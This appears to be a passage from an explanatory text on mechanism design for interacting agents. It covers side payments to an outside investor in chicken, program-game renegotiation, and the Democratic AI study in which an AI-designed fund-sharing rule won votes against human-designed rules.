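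When the players can't improve the game by paying each other, they may be able to do so by involving an outsider. Suppose the payoffs in chicken add up to 6 unless both players dare, in which case each loses 9. The players agree never to crash. If both tokens are "dare", they take a peaceful outcome instead but pay 24 points to an outside investor, so each still ends up at −9. They sell the investor the right to this payment beforehand. If each player independently dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a point, and each player gains a third of a point by selling it. The agents still lose as much when both dare, but the investor now receives the points that a crash would have destroyed.

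Agents that are readable programs could use a different method. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes "renegotiation", in which programs first work out what they would do by default. If the result would be wasteful, as when two sellers' agents both refuse to yield, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both.

All of these methods depend on commitments that the other side can trust. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that the players can verify afterward, which firms may find easier to offer than access to their agents' code. A customer facing a firm's agent usually can't make such a commitment alone, but a marketplace might set the rules for both. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers this kind of choice, where a third party picks the game two people will play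 without knowing how they would play it.

### Rules that people vote for

A designer can let the people affected choose between rules instead of choosing a fairness measure. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four people play an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of up to 10 coins each. Players could put coins into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a rule divided it among them.

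Three of the rules come from political philosophy. *Strict egalitarian* divides the fund equally. *Libertarian* gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. *Liberal egalitarian* pays each player according to the fraction of their coins they contributed. Suppose one player has 10 coins, the others have 2 each, and everyone contributes half. The last column shows the results of real votes between each rule and one designed by an AI, across all the starting amounts.

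| Rule | Rich player gets back | Each poor player gets back | Rich player's gain from contributing 5 coins instead of 0 | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 3.2 | 3.2 | −3 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 8 | 1.6 | +3 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.2 | 3.2 | −1.8 | 54.5% |

The payoffs explain much of what people did. Under the strict egalitarian rule, contributions fell over time because players could free-ride on others' contributions. Under the libertarian rule, contributions rose, but the inequality remained. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players learned to contribute but the rich player didn't contribute more, which left less to share.

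Koster and colleagues trained the AI on simulated players that imitated how people contribute and vote, and rewarded it for winning votes. Its rule paid people roughly according to the fraction of their funds they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. This helped the poor players without rewarding free riders. The rule also won 63.3 percent of the votes against human referees, who had practiced for about an hour and earned money for each vote. In the most unequal groups, however, it got 47.4 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule, a shortfall that could be due to chance.

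Three of the four players were poor, so an AI could have tried to win by taking everything from the rich one. A second AI, trained on simulated players who only maximized their own earnings, did nearly that. With real people, the rich players soon stopped contributing, the groups earned less, and the poor majority did badly because it needed the rich players' money. A majority of people, 57.2 percent, preferred the first AI's rule.

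That protection depends on being able to withhold something, and human drivers can't withhold the road from automated cars. They make up 60 percent of the traffic in the Ingolstadt example, so for now they could vote down selfish routing. Once most people ride in automated cars, those riders could vote to allow it, however much time the remaining drivers lose.
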